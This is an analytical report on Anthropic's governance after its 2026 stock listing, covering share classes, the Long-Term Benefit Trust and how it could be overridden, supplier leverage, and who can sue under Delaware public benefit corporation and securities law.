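Many American companies once used staggered boards to deter hostile takeovers. Most large ones have since returned to electing all directors annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Anthropic has a particular reason to stagger its board, since it has long warned that authoritarian governments or criminals could gain control of powerful AI. A staggered board slows a takeover, giving the board and regulators more time to object.

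The Trust will matter more once the founders are gone. It will still elect four directors, while the other three will be elected by many shareholders who may agree on little. The founders, a potential ally of the Trust, will no longer be able to defeat a merger in a shareholder vote, so the board would be the main obstacle to a buyer most shareholders liked. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might prevent a badly managed sale of the company but overlook a dangerous model.

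### Large owners without a general vote

After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each owns more than the seven founders combined. All of their stock is Class N, so neither has any say in who sits on the board.

Both companies sell AI models that compete with Claude. They also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee. Anthropic called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" in its prospectus. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Because their stock carries no votes, however, the two competitors cannot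 help choose Anthropic's directors.

Voting rights would add little to Amazon's and Google's power at present. If Class N shares carried one vote each, the two companies would together have about 14 percent of the general vote, because the founders would still have 50.1 percent. Once the Class F share had expired, the same stakes would give them about 28 percent, which could decide an election in which many small shareholders did not vote. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12 percent. It chose not to waive that limit for the listing.

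Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering. They too received only Class N shares, Zinner reports. If any of these owners sells to an unaffiliated investor, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote.

Contracts give the suppliers other kinds of leverage:

- **Spending commitments.** Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power.
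- **Sales.** About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. These companies can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.
- **Finance.** Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate is 13 percent on any that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period. Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets, and AMD's depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips.

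These terms could affect a decision about a dangerous model even if no supplier asks for anything. If the board delays a profitable release, Anthropic still owes its suppliers the agreed sums. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Lower sales could also make it miss Google's revenue targets, although this matters less since the listing. Only $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after the private sale, while Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales of stock.

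Zinner rightly cautions that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The fixed payments are the greater concern, because they make caution expensive even if every supplier behaves well.

### The investors' objection

Large investors have campaigned against unequal voting rights for years. Shareholders bear the losses when managers make mistakes, and voting lets them replace the directors responsible. At Anthropic, public investors cannot replace directors while the founders agree with one another. The company said in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

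Anthropic replies that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and need protection from market pressure to carry it out. It cites past decisions such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not developing image and video generators. It made those decisions as a private company, so they show that its leaders will give up some revenue but not how they will behave when the share price falls.

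Investors have often accepted such terms. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, and reported by Lichtenberg. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class. Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

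These figures weaken the claim that investors without votes usually lose money. They do not show that founder control causes higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. Three years is a short time to judge a structure that could last decades. The returns also measure only shareholders' gains, and the Trust exists largely for people who own no shares.

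Protection from shareholders does not always favor safety. For years Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds extra votes, resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, Reuters reported. If Anthropic's public investors became more worried about its models than its founders were, they could not outvote the founders and would have to persuade them, the Trust or the directors the Trust had elected.

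## How the Trust can be changed or abolished

Anthropic's trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the Trust, even if every trustee objects. Anthropic included this override in the Trust's original design in 2023, when founders, staff and investors shared the votes. Since the listing, the seven co-founders have held 50.1 percent of the general vote and employees have had a special vote of their own, which changes who could realistically use the override.

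### Why Anthropic wanted an override

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 statement that introduced the arrangement, Anthropic said it wanted a structure "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", but also thought that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. If nobody could change the Trust, a bad rule or a bad group of trustees who kept choosing like-minded successors could last for decades.

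Most corrections don't need an override, though. Trustees would presumably agree to fix a drafting mistake, and Anthropic expected to make most changes with their consent. The power to override them matters only when the trustees are the problem, or when someone thinks they are. An investor who is losing money may find it hard to tell trustees who are failing at their job from trustees who are doing it by holding back a profitable model.

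No rule can reliably distinguish these cases, so Anthropic relied on the size of the required majority. In principle, almost everyone would oppose truly bad trustees, but some would still defend trustees who merely cost investors money. Anthropic planned to increase the required majority as the Trust gained board seats, because there would be less to correct after some experience and the stakes would be higher. The Trust has had the right to all four seats since February 2026, so under that plan the required majority should now be at or near its highest.

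### Three routes in the original design

Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a change that materially affects the Trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree on it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree on it, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders, meaning some set proportion well above half, approves it without the trustees.

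The time limit on agreements with directors makes sense because trustees who can choose most of the board could elect friendly directors and then agree with them to enlarge the Trust's powers. The period for such agreements should have ended by February 2026. If the rest of the 2023 design still applies, trustees now need stockholder approval to change the Trust, and no ordinary stockholder vote can pass if the founders oppose it.

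Anthropic rewrote its charter for the listing, so the details of these rules may have changed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that any change to the structure still needs substantial agreement from several parties.

### The charter and the Trust Agreement

Two accounts of Anthropic's charter seem to disagree about whether it contains an override, but they cover different versions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older version and found that any change to the article on Class T stock required a special level of stockholder support, the "Transfer Approval Threshold". In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Under that version, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both a supermajority of several classes of shares and the Trust's consent.

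Both readings can be correct. The threshold sets how many votes other stockholders must supply, but it does not determine whether they can act without the Trust. Delaware law also generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter change that would harm its special rights, and the Trust is the only holder of Class T. As long as the trustees decide how to vote that stock, they can refuse to approve such a change.

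From this, loops concluded that the Trust Agreement must contain the means of dismantling the Trust. The lawyers' account is consistent with this, since it describes a single amendment process for the agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. The override probably works in two steps. A supermajority first amends the Trust Agreement over the trustees' objections, and the amended agreement then requires them to give up the Class T share or transfer it to someone else. The charter would still require the Trust's consent, but the trustees would no longer be free to withhold it.

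Only the text of the agreement could confirm this, and in early October 2026 neither it nor the Voting Agreement was public. Outsiders therefore could not check the exact majority needed for an override, which shares counted toward it, or whether the trustees would lose their power at once or after a waiting period. Even a few months' delay would matter, because the trustees could use that time to explain themselves in public or to replace directors.

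The late-October registration statement added some detail, mainly about which groups have a say in changing or abolishing the Trust. The proportions of votes now required and any waiting period remain much less certain than how ordinary votes are divided.

### What an 85 percent rule would mean

Reports put the required majority at 75 percent in 2023 and later at 85 percent. Anthropic itself wrote only of "sufficiently large supermajorities" in 2023. An 85 percent rule would fit its plan to raise the required majority over time.

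Suppose that abolishing the Trust took 85 percent of all general votes after the listing, with the founders' Class F share carrying 50.1 percent and Class A the other 49.9 percent. If the founders voted against abolition, it would fail even if every Class A holder supported it. If they voted for it, they would still need 34.9 percentage points from Class A, which is about 70 percent of Class A votes.

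With their own Class A stock included, the founders hold about 58.8 points and everyone else holds 41.2. The founders would then need 26.2 of those 41.2 points, or about 64 percent of the other Class A votes.

| Required share of the general vote | If the Class F share votes against | Class A support needed if the Class F share votes in favor | Support needed from other Class A holders if the founders also vote all their own Class A stock in favor |
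|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Abolition fails | About 50% | About 39% |
| 85% | Abolition fails | About 70% | About 64% |

At a 75 percent threshold, the founders could therefore abolish the Trust even if most other Class A holders objected, whereas at 85 percent they would need a clear majority of those holders to agree.

People who bought shares in the offering would have little influence in either case. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion comes to about 980 million shares, or roughly a tenth of Class A. To block a proposal that needs 85 percent of the vote and has the founders' support, opponents would need about 30 percent of Class A, so the new investors would need help from earlier investors or staff. But if the rule counts all outstanding votes, as such rules often do, unvoted shares would count against abolition, so the many small investors who never vote would protect the Trust.

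### Founders and employees since the listing

The override may no longer depend on Class A holders. Employees' Class E shares give them a say in any attempt to abolish the Trust. Popular AI describes these shares as carrying votes on "specified protections".

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the founders would need to persuade their employees rather than 70 percent of Class A holders. The 85 percent figure would then belong to either an older rule or an alternative to the employee vote.

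Employees are a check on the founders in some respects. They have no guaranteed place among the company's leaders, many joined because of its mission, and some test the models for danger. Their votes don't depend on how much stock they own, so a junior safety researcher need not be outvoted by an early employee who owns far more shares. This appears to be the purpose of giving employees a separate class.

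But the employees who vote work for the founders. Suppose the directors elected by the Trust hold back a model that might help someone attack a power grid, and the founders think the evidence from the tests is too weak to justify the delay. The founders ask the staff to vote the Trust out. Each employee then has to weigh a manager's opinion, the falling value of their own shares and the risk to people outside the company. A secret ballot would relieve some of the pressure from managers but none of the financial pressure. Through years of hiring, the company's leaders also decide who gets to vote.

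### Ways around the Trust

Anyone without the votes to abolish the Trust might try to reduce its influence instead. Most ways of doing this need the board's approval, which the Trust's directors can block.

**A merger or sale.** Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it. The founders can carry an ordinary stockholder vote on their own, but the four directors elected by the Trust can vote the deal down first. The charter's wording also matters, because Delaware courts have let mergers remove a class's special rights without a separate vote of that class when the charter did not clearly cover mergers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes the older charter's protections for Class T stock as good but says it is unclear whether they covered every case.

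The Trust elects directors only at Anthropic, so if Anthropic moved its best model to a new company with outside owners, the trustees could keep all their powers but lose most of their influence over the model. Selling nearly all the company's assets would require a stockholder vote, but licensing one model normally would not. The Trust has a right to advance notice of some model transfers, but this helps only if the directors it elected are willing to object.

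A Delaware company can reincorporate in another state if its board and a majority of its voting stock agree. The founders could again supply the stockholder majority. A move would not by itself end the Trust, which is a separate body under Delaware law, but it could weaken the company's internal rules protecting the Class T share.

**Enlarging the board.** Anthropic's filing describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the authorized board, which suggests that the Trust would gain a fifth seat if the board grew from seven to nine. If the charter instead fixed the number of Trust directors at four, the two new seats would end the Trust's majority.

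**Leaving seats empty** requires no vote. While Jay Kreps's old seat was empty, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote could have secured the board's half of the approval for a merger or a move to another state, barring a conflict of interest. There is no sign that he considered doing this, but the vacancy weakened the defense against nearly every other route on this list.

Even with all four seats full, a single lost vote would defeat the defense, and the trustees may be unable to replace the "designated" director if he or she favors a deal they oppose.

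According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required some decisions to have, in addition to a simple majority of directors, the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. Four of seven is only 57 percent, so the Trust's directors could not have approved those matters alone, though they could still have blocked them. Anthropic had removed the rule from the charter by September 2026, but a similar rule may have remained in private agreements with investors until the listing.

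Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic explains these provisions in the filing as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but that is a weak substitute for the Trust, which Anthropic created because it thought such a legal duty was not enough.

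### The argument that the Trust is powerless

In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trustees might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. It could draw only on Anthropic's statement, the lawyers' account and one press article. The listing has since tested several steps of the argument.

If stockholders can abolish the Trust without its consent, the trustees hold their power only as long as stockholders tolerate it. Accounts confirm that such an override existed in 2026. In May of that year, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, called it a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors remove the trustees.

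The essay then suggested that a supermajority might be easy to reach because a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own much of the stock. The listing largely removes this concern about those two companies, because their Class N shares have no general vote. Even if an override counted every economic share equally, their combined 28 percent could block a 75 or 85 percent vote but would fall far short of winning one. The concern about concentration was still reasonable, since a single share held by the founders' company now carries more than half of the general vote.

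The threat of an override might also be enough to sway the trustees without anyone using it. Filings can't settle whether this happens, because if the trustees dropped a plan for fear of being removed, there would be no vote to record, and from outside it would look like ordinary agreement.

Anthropic had not published the percentages, and the essay's harshest conclusion was that doing so would be unlikely to hurt the company unless they were embarrassingly weak. One reader replied that strong terms could be embarrassing too, because investors might fear a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Others answered that large investors would already know the terms, and that Anthropic had itself advertised the Trust's independence. Anthropic's secrecy was poor evidence of what the agreement contained, but it was fair to complain about it, because the company was asking people to trust a safeguard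 they could not examine.

The author asked Anthropic to publish the terms, commit to announcing changes, and say whether the Trust had elected anyone. The author also thought an auditor's impression of the agreement might be enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that he expected the company to publish more. The directors the Trust has chosen are now known. A listed company must promptly tell investors when it amends its charter, but that rule does not necessarily cover every amendment to a separate trust contract.

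The essay raised the suspicion that the right of the company and some long-standing stockholders to enforce the Trust was another way to control it. That suspicion has weakened since a reader explained that a purpose trust needs such an enforcer, and that a power to make trustees follow the rules is different from a power to abolish those rules.

Critics of the essay mostly objected to the word "powerless". One argued that limited power is still power, and would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop the trustees, for instance by a simple majority. This critic put the chance of that below 5 percent and compared the Trust to an American president, who has a veto even though Congress can override it. Another reader answered that a president who faces a united and hostile supermajority has no veto in practice.

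The comparison shows that the Trust's power depends on how divided its opponents are. Since the listing, a simple majority would be far too low a threshold, because the founders could reach it alone, with one share. The Trust is therefore stronger than the essay suggested only if the override requires much more than half the vote, or the agreement of a group that the founders do not control.

### Who could use the override, and against whom

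*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* welcomed the override as the most important difference between Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's. The paper argued that the override made a destructive fight less likely by bringing the trustees closer to investors and reducing the trustees' power over them.

That reasoning predates the public filing about the founders' share, and the listing changes who poses a threat to the trustees. Suppose investors are angry about a delayed model but the founders support the delay. If abolishing the Trust requires a large majority of the general vote or the founders' participation, the founders' share prevents the investors from removing the trustees.

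If the founders want to release the model and the trustees' directors refuse, the founders start with either 50.1 percent of the general vote or one of the two groups needed to overrule the Trust. They can also argue their case to employees every day, while the trustees are at most five outsiders working part-time. The founders still cannot abolish the Trust alone, as long as the threshold is as high as reports suggest or the employees' vote is separate, but they are much closer to doing so than anyone else.

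This second dispute is closer to the Trust's purpose. The executives decide which models to build and which to propose selling, and the seven founders include the chief executive and the president. The Trust is meant to make leaders check for catastrophic risks, so it has to be able to disagree with them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that the founders also helped choose the first trustees. He thought this might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders still have their voting power, but their influence through those appointments is fading because only one of the first trustees remains.

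One reader of the 2024 essay proposed a different override, which would count the square root of each holder's shares, so that someone with a hundred times as many shares would have only ten times the votes. Employees and other small holders would count for more, and a few large holders could not dominate. The same reader recognized that a large owner could get around this by splitting its stake among shell companies. The proposed remedy, taking votes away from shares that change hands, would be awkward for a company whose shares trade every day. Class E avoids the problem by giving employees votes that they cannot buy more of. The founders would face a stronger check if some of the votes needed to abolish the Trust belonged to people who neither work for them nor gain from the release of a model.

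## Who can go to court over the mission

Delaware law lets very few people sue a company for neglecting its mission. A person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt have no standing to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Other claims exist, but most concern money, information or board seats.

| Claimant | Can sue over | Against | Prospects |
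|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Poor balancing, failed oversight, false statements to investors | Directors; for false statements, also the company | Poor if the board was careful; better if a specific statement was false |
| Directors | Access to records, disputed board seats | The company | Good, but a win does not stop a release |
| Trustees | Board seats, notice, information | The company | Good where the terms are clear |
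| The company | Trustees' breaches of the Trust's rules | The trustees | Unlikely while directors elected by the Trust hold a majority |
| Employees | Retaliation, denial of a Class E vote | The company | Depends on what they reported |
| The public | Injuries and other losses | The company | No claim under the balancing duty |
| State attorneys general | Abuse of a charter, misuse of charitable assets | The company or a charity | Remote at Anthropic, stronger at OpenAI's Foundation |

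### Two million dollars' worth of shares

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law creates the balancing duty, and section 367 allows only shareholders to sue to enforce it. Under the current text in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

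At the $83 offer price (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 550,000. Two percent of the company would be about 266 million shares, worth $22 billion. Even 2 percent of the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic (2026) counted at the close of the offering would cost almost $1.9 billion. The test uses the market price on the day of the suit, so plaintiffs would need about 20,600 shares at $97 and 50,000 at $40.

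The listing therefore made this claim far easier to bring. When private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a 2 percent stake was worth about $19 billion. OpenAI has not listed, so its shareholders still need the full 2 percent, worth about $25 billion at the valuation it was seeking in December.

Eligibility to sue under Section 367 depends on share ownership, not voting power. Amazon and Google can easily meet the threshold even though they have no general vote at Anthropic. The Trust probably cannot meet it alone, because it owns a single share with no economic value. It would have to sue together with shareholders who own enough stock, and the trustees cannot supply that stock themselves because they must be financially disinterested.

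A safety group could also gain the right to sue by buying about $2 million of stock, but it would have to plan ahead. Many suits against directors are derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money. For these suits, section 327 requires the shareholder to have owned stock when the disputed conduct took place, so the group could not wait for a bad release and then buy shares. Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) shows that the ownership threshold once covered only derivative suits. Since a 2020 amendment, it has applied to every kind of action to enforce the balancing duty.

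### What the plaintiffs must show

Plaintiffs who own enough stock to sue must still overcome section 365, which protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions that a person of sound judgment could approve. Law360 compares this to the business judgment rule, under which courts leave honest and careful decisions to the board.

The July 2026 ruling in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* shows how hard this protection is to overcome. MPower, the student lender in that case, had asked a committee of three directors to review the financing, and the plaintiffs conceded that none of the three had a stake in it. Their complaint challenged the search for other lenders. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what type of company MPower was.

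Vice Chancellor Cook held that plaintiffs who claim a PBC board was uninformed must allege facts about all three interests the board must balance. These plaintiffs had addressed only the shareholders' financial interests. He also read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would enter it. Plaintiffs rarely prove waste. He dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so they could not file it again.

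He left open whether courts should review the sale of control of a PBC more closely, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. That could matter in a takeover of Anthropic, but it would be much less relevant to a decision about a model, which does not transfer control of the company.

Directors are also unlikely to have to pay damages themselves. Delaware law lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most listed companies' charters do so. Under Section 365, a director with no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by balancing competing interests badly, unless the charter provides otherwise.

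### Shareholders sue because the board withheld a model

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a model that might help someone attack a power grid. A rival launches a similar model, Anthropic loses $5 billion in sales, and Anthropic's shares fall by a fifth from the offer price. A pension fund with 50,000 shares, still worth about $3.3 million, sues the directors for ignoring shareholders' interests.

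The case concerns the balancing duty, so the court would apply the test in section 365. The minutes show that the directors read the safety report, saw an estimate of the lost sales and discussed a limited release. None of them stood to gain from the delay. Giving up $5 billion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe is hardly waste, even if the tests were inconclusive. The court would probably dismiss the case before the fund could question any director under oath.

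The fund's chances improve if a director who voted for the delay had a large investment in the rival. Unlike stock in the PBC itself, a stake in a competitor is an ordinary conflict of interest. The fund could then argue that the director was disloyal, and the director might have to pay damages. A court could also set aside a defective decision and make the board decide again, but it would be very unlikely to order the company to release the model.

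### Shareholders sue because the board released it

Now suppose the board releases the model despite the warning. Criminals use it to black out a city, Anthropic's shares halve, and the same fund sues the directors for giving too little weight to people outside the company. If they read the safety report and discussed it properly, section 365 protects them here too.

A board that studied the expected revenue closely but never asked who could get hurt might also defeat the claim. Morrison Foerster thinks Cook's reasoning might allow a director to do this by showing attention to any one of the three interests, but the firm advises boards not to rely on this and to record their consideration of all three. If later courts adopt this lenient reading, a board could satisfy the test by considering only money, even though the test was written to make it consider more.

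The fund has a better claim under directors' duty of oversight, which also applies to ordinary companies. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and they must respond to clear warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. A similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

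The oversight claim fits a case where the safety team's report never reached the board, or where directors received repeated warnings and did nothing. It is weak if they discussed an uncertain warning and took the risk. Section 367's threshold should not apply, because the claim does not depend on the balancing duty. A charter cannot shield directors from liability for bad faith, so they or their insurers might have to pay. But the money would go to Anthropic, not to the people who lost power.

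Neither claim is likely to prevent the blackout. A court can stop a company from acting, but shareholders usually learn of a release when it happens, and a valuable new model tends to please them. The delay in the earlier case gives investors a reason to sue immediately, while a reckless release gives most of them a reason only after something has gone wrong. Careful directors should win either lawsuit, but those who dislike being sued may lean toward release because a delay would bring a lawsuit sooner.

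### Safety statements in a prospectus

Investors usually have a better chance of winning when they sue over what a company told them. Dammann (2024) observes that many companies try to persuade investors, customers and employees that they care about more than profit, and that PBCs lead this effort. Such statements carry legal risk once a company sells shares to the public.

Section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a false or incomplete registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

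If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 after a false safety statement came to light, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $26 billion across all 1.127 billion shares in the offering. The award would be smaller if Anthropic could show that something else caused part of the fall. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors must also show that their own shares came from the offering. This may be difficult for people who bought on the open market, because employees could sell shares there from the first day.

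For later statements, such as blog posts and interviews, investors normally rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Courts often dismiss suits over vague aspirations, because reasonable investors do not rely on them. Anthropic's aim of "responsible development" would be hard to prove false. Its cover page also describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which is easier to test because a secret investment by one of them could make it untrue. The softer phrase "intended to operate as an independent body" describes a plan, so an investor would need evidence that Anthropic never had that plan or knew that the trustees were not independent.

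The same goes for statements about safety. A company can safely print "We take safety seriously", but "we test every model for this danger before release" becomes a problem if it skipped a test. Warning investors about a risk does not necessarily protect the company either, because it can mislead them by saying something might happen when it already has.

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures from Anthropic, including "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its governance structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, and could produce decisions against investors' financial interests. These warnings make a securities suit over a decision to withhold a model much harder, because buyers could hardly claim that the company hadn't disclosed the risk.

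Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people who aren't investors. This imbalance follows from the purpose of securities law, which is to protect people who buy shares. A company that accurately discloses a danger can go on to create it and still comply fully with that law.

Anthropic has begun to say more about its mission outside the prospectus. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes further than the PBC statute requires, since the company published it and promised a new one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The report includes checkable claims, such as that security staff found more than 33,000 serious software flaws with Claude. Investors could sue if such a claim were false and important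 to the share price, but other readers generally could not.

### Who can enforce the Trust

The Trust's trustees have legal duties of their own, but because it is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who could sue them for neglecting those duties. Attorneys general can sue the trustees of charitable trusts, but Delaware's purpose trust statute deals with noncharitable purposes. The statute allows the trust's own contract to name enforcers instead.

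Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, under the Trust Agreement, the company could go to court, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing, so investors can check the current rules. If the 2023 test still applies, Amazon and Google may qualify, since it depended on equity and not on votes. People who bought shares in November would have to hold them longer before they could qualify.

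These enforcers can ask a court to make the trustees follow the Trust's purpose or, in a serious case, to remove them. An eligible shareholder could claim that the trustees had abandoned the purpose if they repeatedly ignored evidence that their directors were releasing dangerous models. Another could make the same claim if the trustees blocked every profitable project, because the purpose includes combining profit with the mission. Judges generally leave trustees' honest decisions alone, so either claim would need strong evidence.

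Anthropic is poorly placed to sue the trustees, because its board would have to approve the suit and the trustees elect most of the board. The directors might sue if they had fallen out with the trustees, but the trustees could replace most of them first. The shareholders who qualify to sue don't depend on the trustees in this way, but most of them have a great deal of money in the company. Nobody on the 2023 list represents only the public.

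### What trustees and directors can demand

The trustees can go to court to protect their rights. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they had elected, they could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who holds the seat, and the court handles such disputes quickly. They could also enforce their right to advance notice of certain major actions, perhaps by asking the court to stop the transfer of a model until they had been notified.

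Under a separate agreement, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A judge could order Anthropic to hand over a safety report it had no good reason to withhold. The right to resources might cover the trustees' own lawyers, though Anthropic would likely resist paying for a suit against itself.

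The trustees have little else to enforce. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they could not get a court order to delay a model just because they thought it was dangerous. By comparison, Ben & Jerry's independent board has sued the company's owner over powers the board received in a merger contract.

Individual directors have a strong right to see the company's records for purposes connected with their role. If management kept the safety team's tests from a director, the director could ask the Court of Chancery for them and would probably win. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that directors cannot sue on the company's behalf merely because they sit on the board. A director elected by the Trust who loses a vote on a release can object in the minutes, tell the trustees or resign.

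The objection in the minutes may be useful later, because shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect a company's records. Morrison Foerster notes that companies generally have to produce board minutes in response. Lawyers often make such a request before deciding whether to sue.

### Employees, the public and attorneys general

Employees who own stock can sue as shareholders, and they can pool their holdings. Fifty employees with 500 shares each would together own about $2.1 million of stock at the offer price, enough for a balancing claim. Their Class E shares would add little to that total because they have no market value, but employees could sue if the company denied them a vote that those shares carry.

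The listing also gave staff the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. A researcher fired for reporting that test results contradicted the prospectus could seek reinstatement and lost pay, but one who complained only that a model was dangerous might have to rely on a different law.

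People outside the company can sue only under laws other than the PBC statute, such as those on negligence, defective products or consumer protection. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI already faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Courts in these cases decide whether the company caused the harm and is legally responsible for it. How its directors weighed profit against the mission is at most evidence. Large damages could still give a board a financial reason to be careful, which the balancing duty does not.

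The PBC statute gives attorneys general no special power to enforce the public benefit. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers, but this is a drastic remedy for a disputed product launch. Attorneys general do supervise the assets of charities, which is why the Delaware and California attorneys general could set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

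### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's mission in court came from a donor. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in California, alleging that they had broken their promise to run the company as a charity for the public's benefit.

Musk had left OpenAI's board and owned no stock in its commercial company, so he could not sue as a director or shareholder. He based his case on his gifts and on what he said OpenAI's leaders had promised him in return. Donors often lack standing to police a charity, which the law mostly leaves to attorneys general, but a donor who attached enforceable conditions to a gift may have a claim. Musk got further than most donors and took his case to a jury.

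In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued, though she offered an early trial. OpenAI completed its conversion to a PBC that October. At the trial in 2026, former board members testified that Altman had misled them, Fortune reports. On 18 May the jury ruled against Musk.

A jury's verdict does not set a precedent for other courts, so a donor to another charity could still sue. A donor lawsuit would not work against Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company and took its money from investors. Even with Musk's resources, getting a verdict took 21 months, and by then OpenAI had been operating under its new structure for almost seven months.

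## What trustees know, who they are and what they have done

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who are careless about a dangerous model, but only if the trustees know about the model. The company makes its clearest promises to keep them informed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks.

### How a safety report reaches the trustees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some it uses only internally. It describes the tests, safeguards and remaining danger, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger.

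Staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what to do with the models. They do not have to send the report to the board and the trustees until they have approved it. They must then include their decision and the colleagues' criticism.

The trustees therefore normally see the report after the executives have decided. The criticism is perhaps the most useful thing they receive, because it can reveal a dispute that the final report plays down. If the safety team thinks a model might help someone attack a power grid and the executives disagree, the trustees can read both views.

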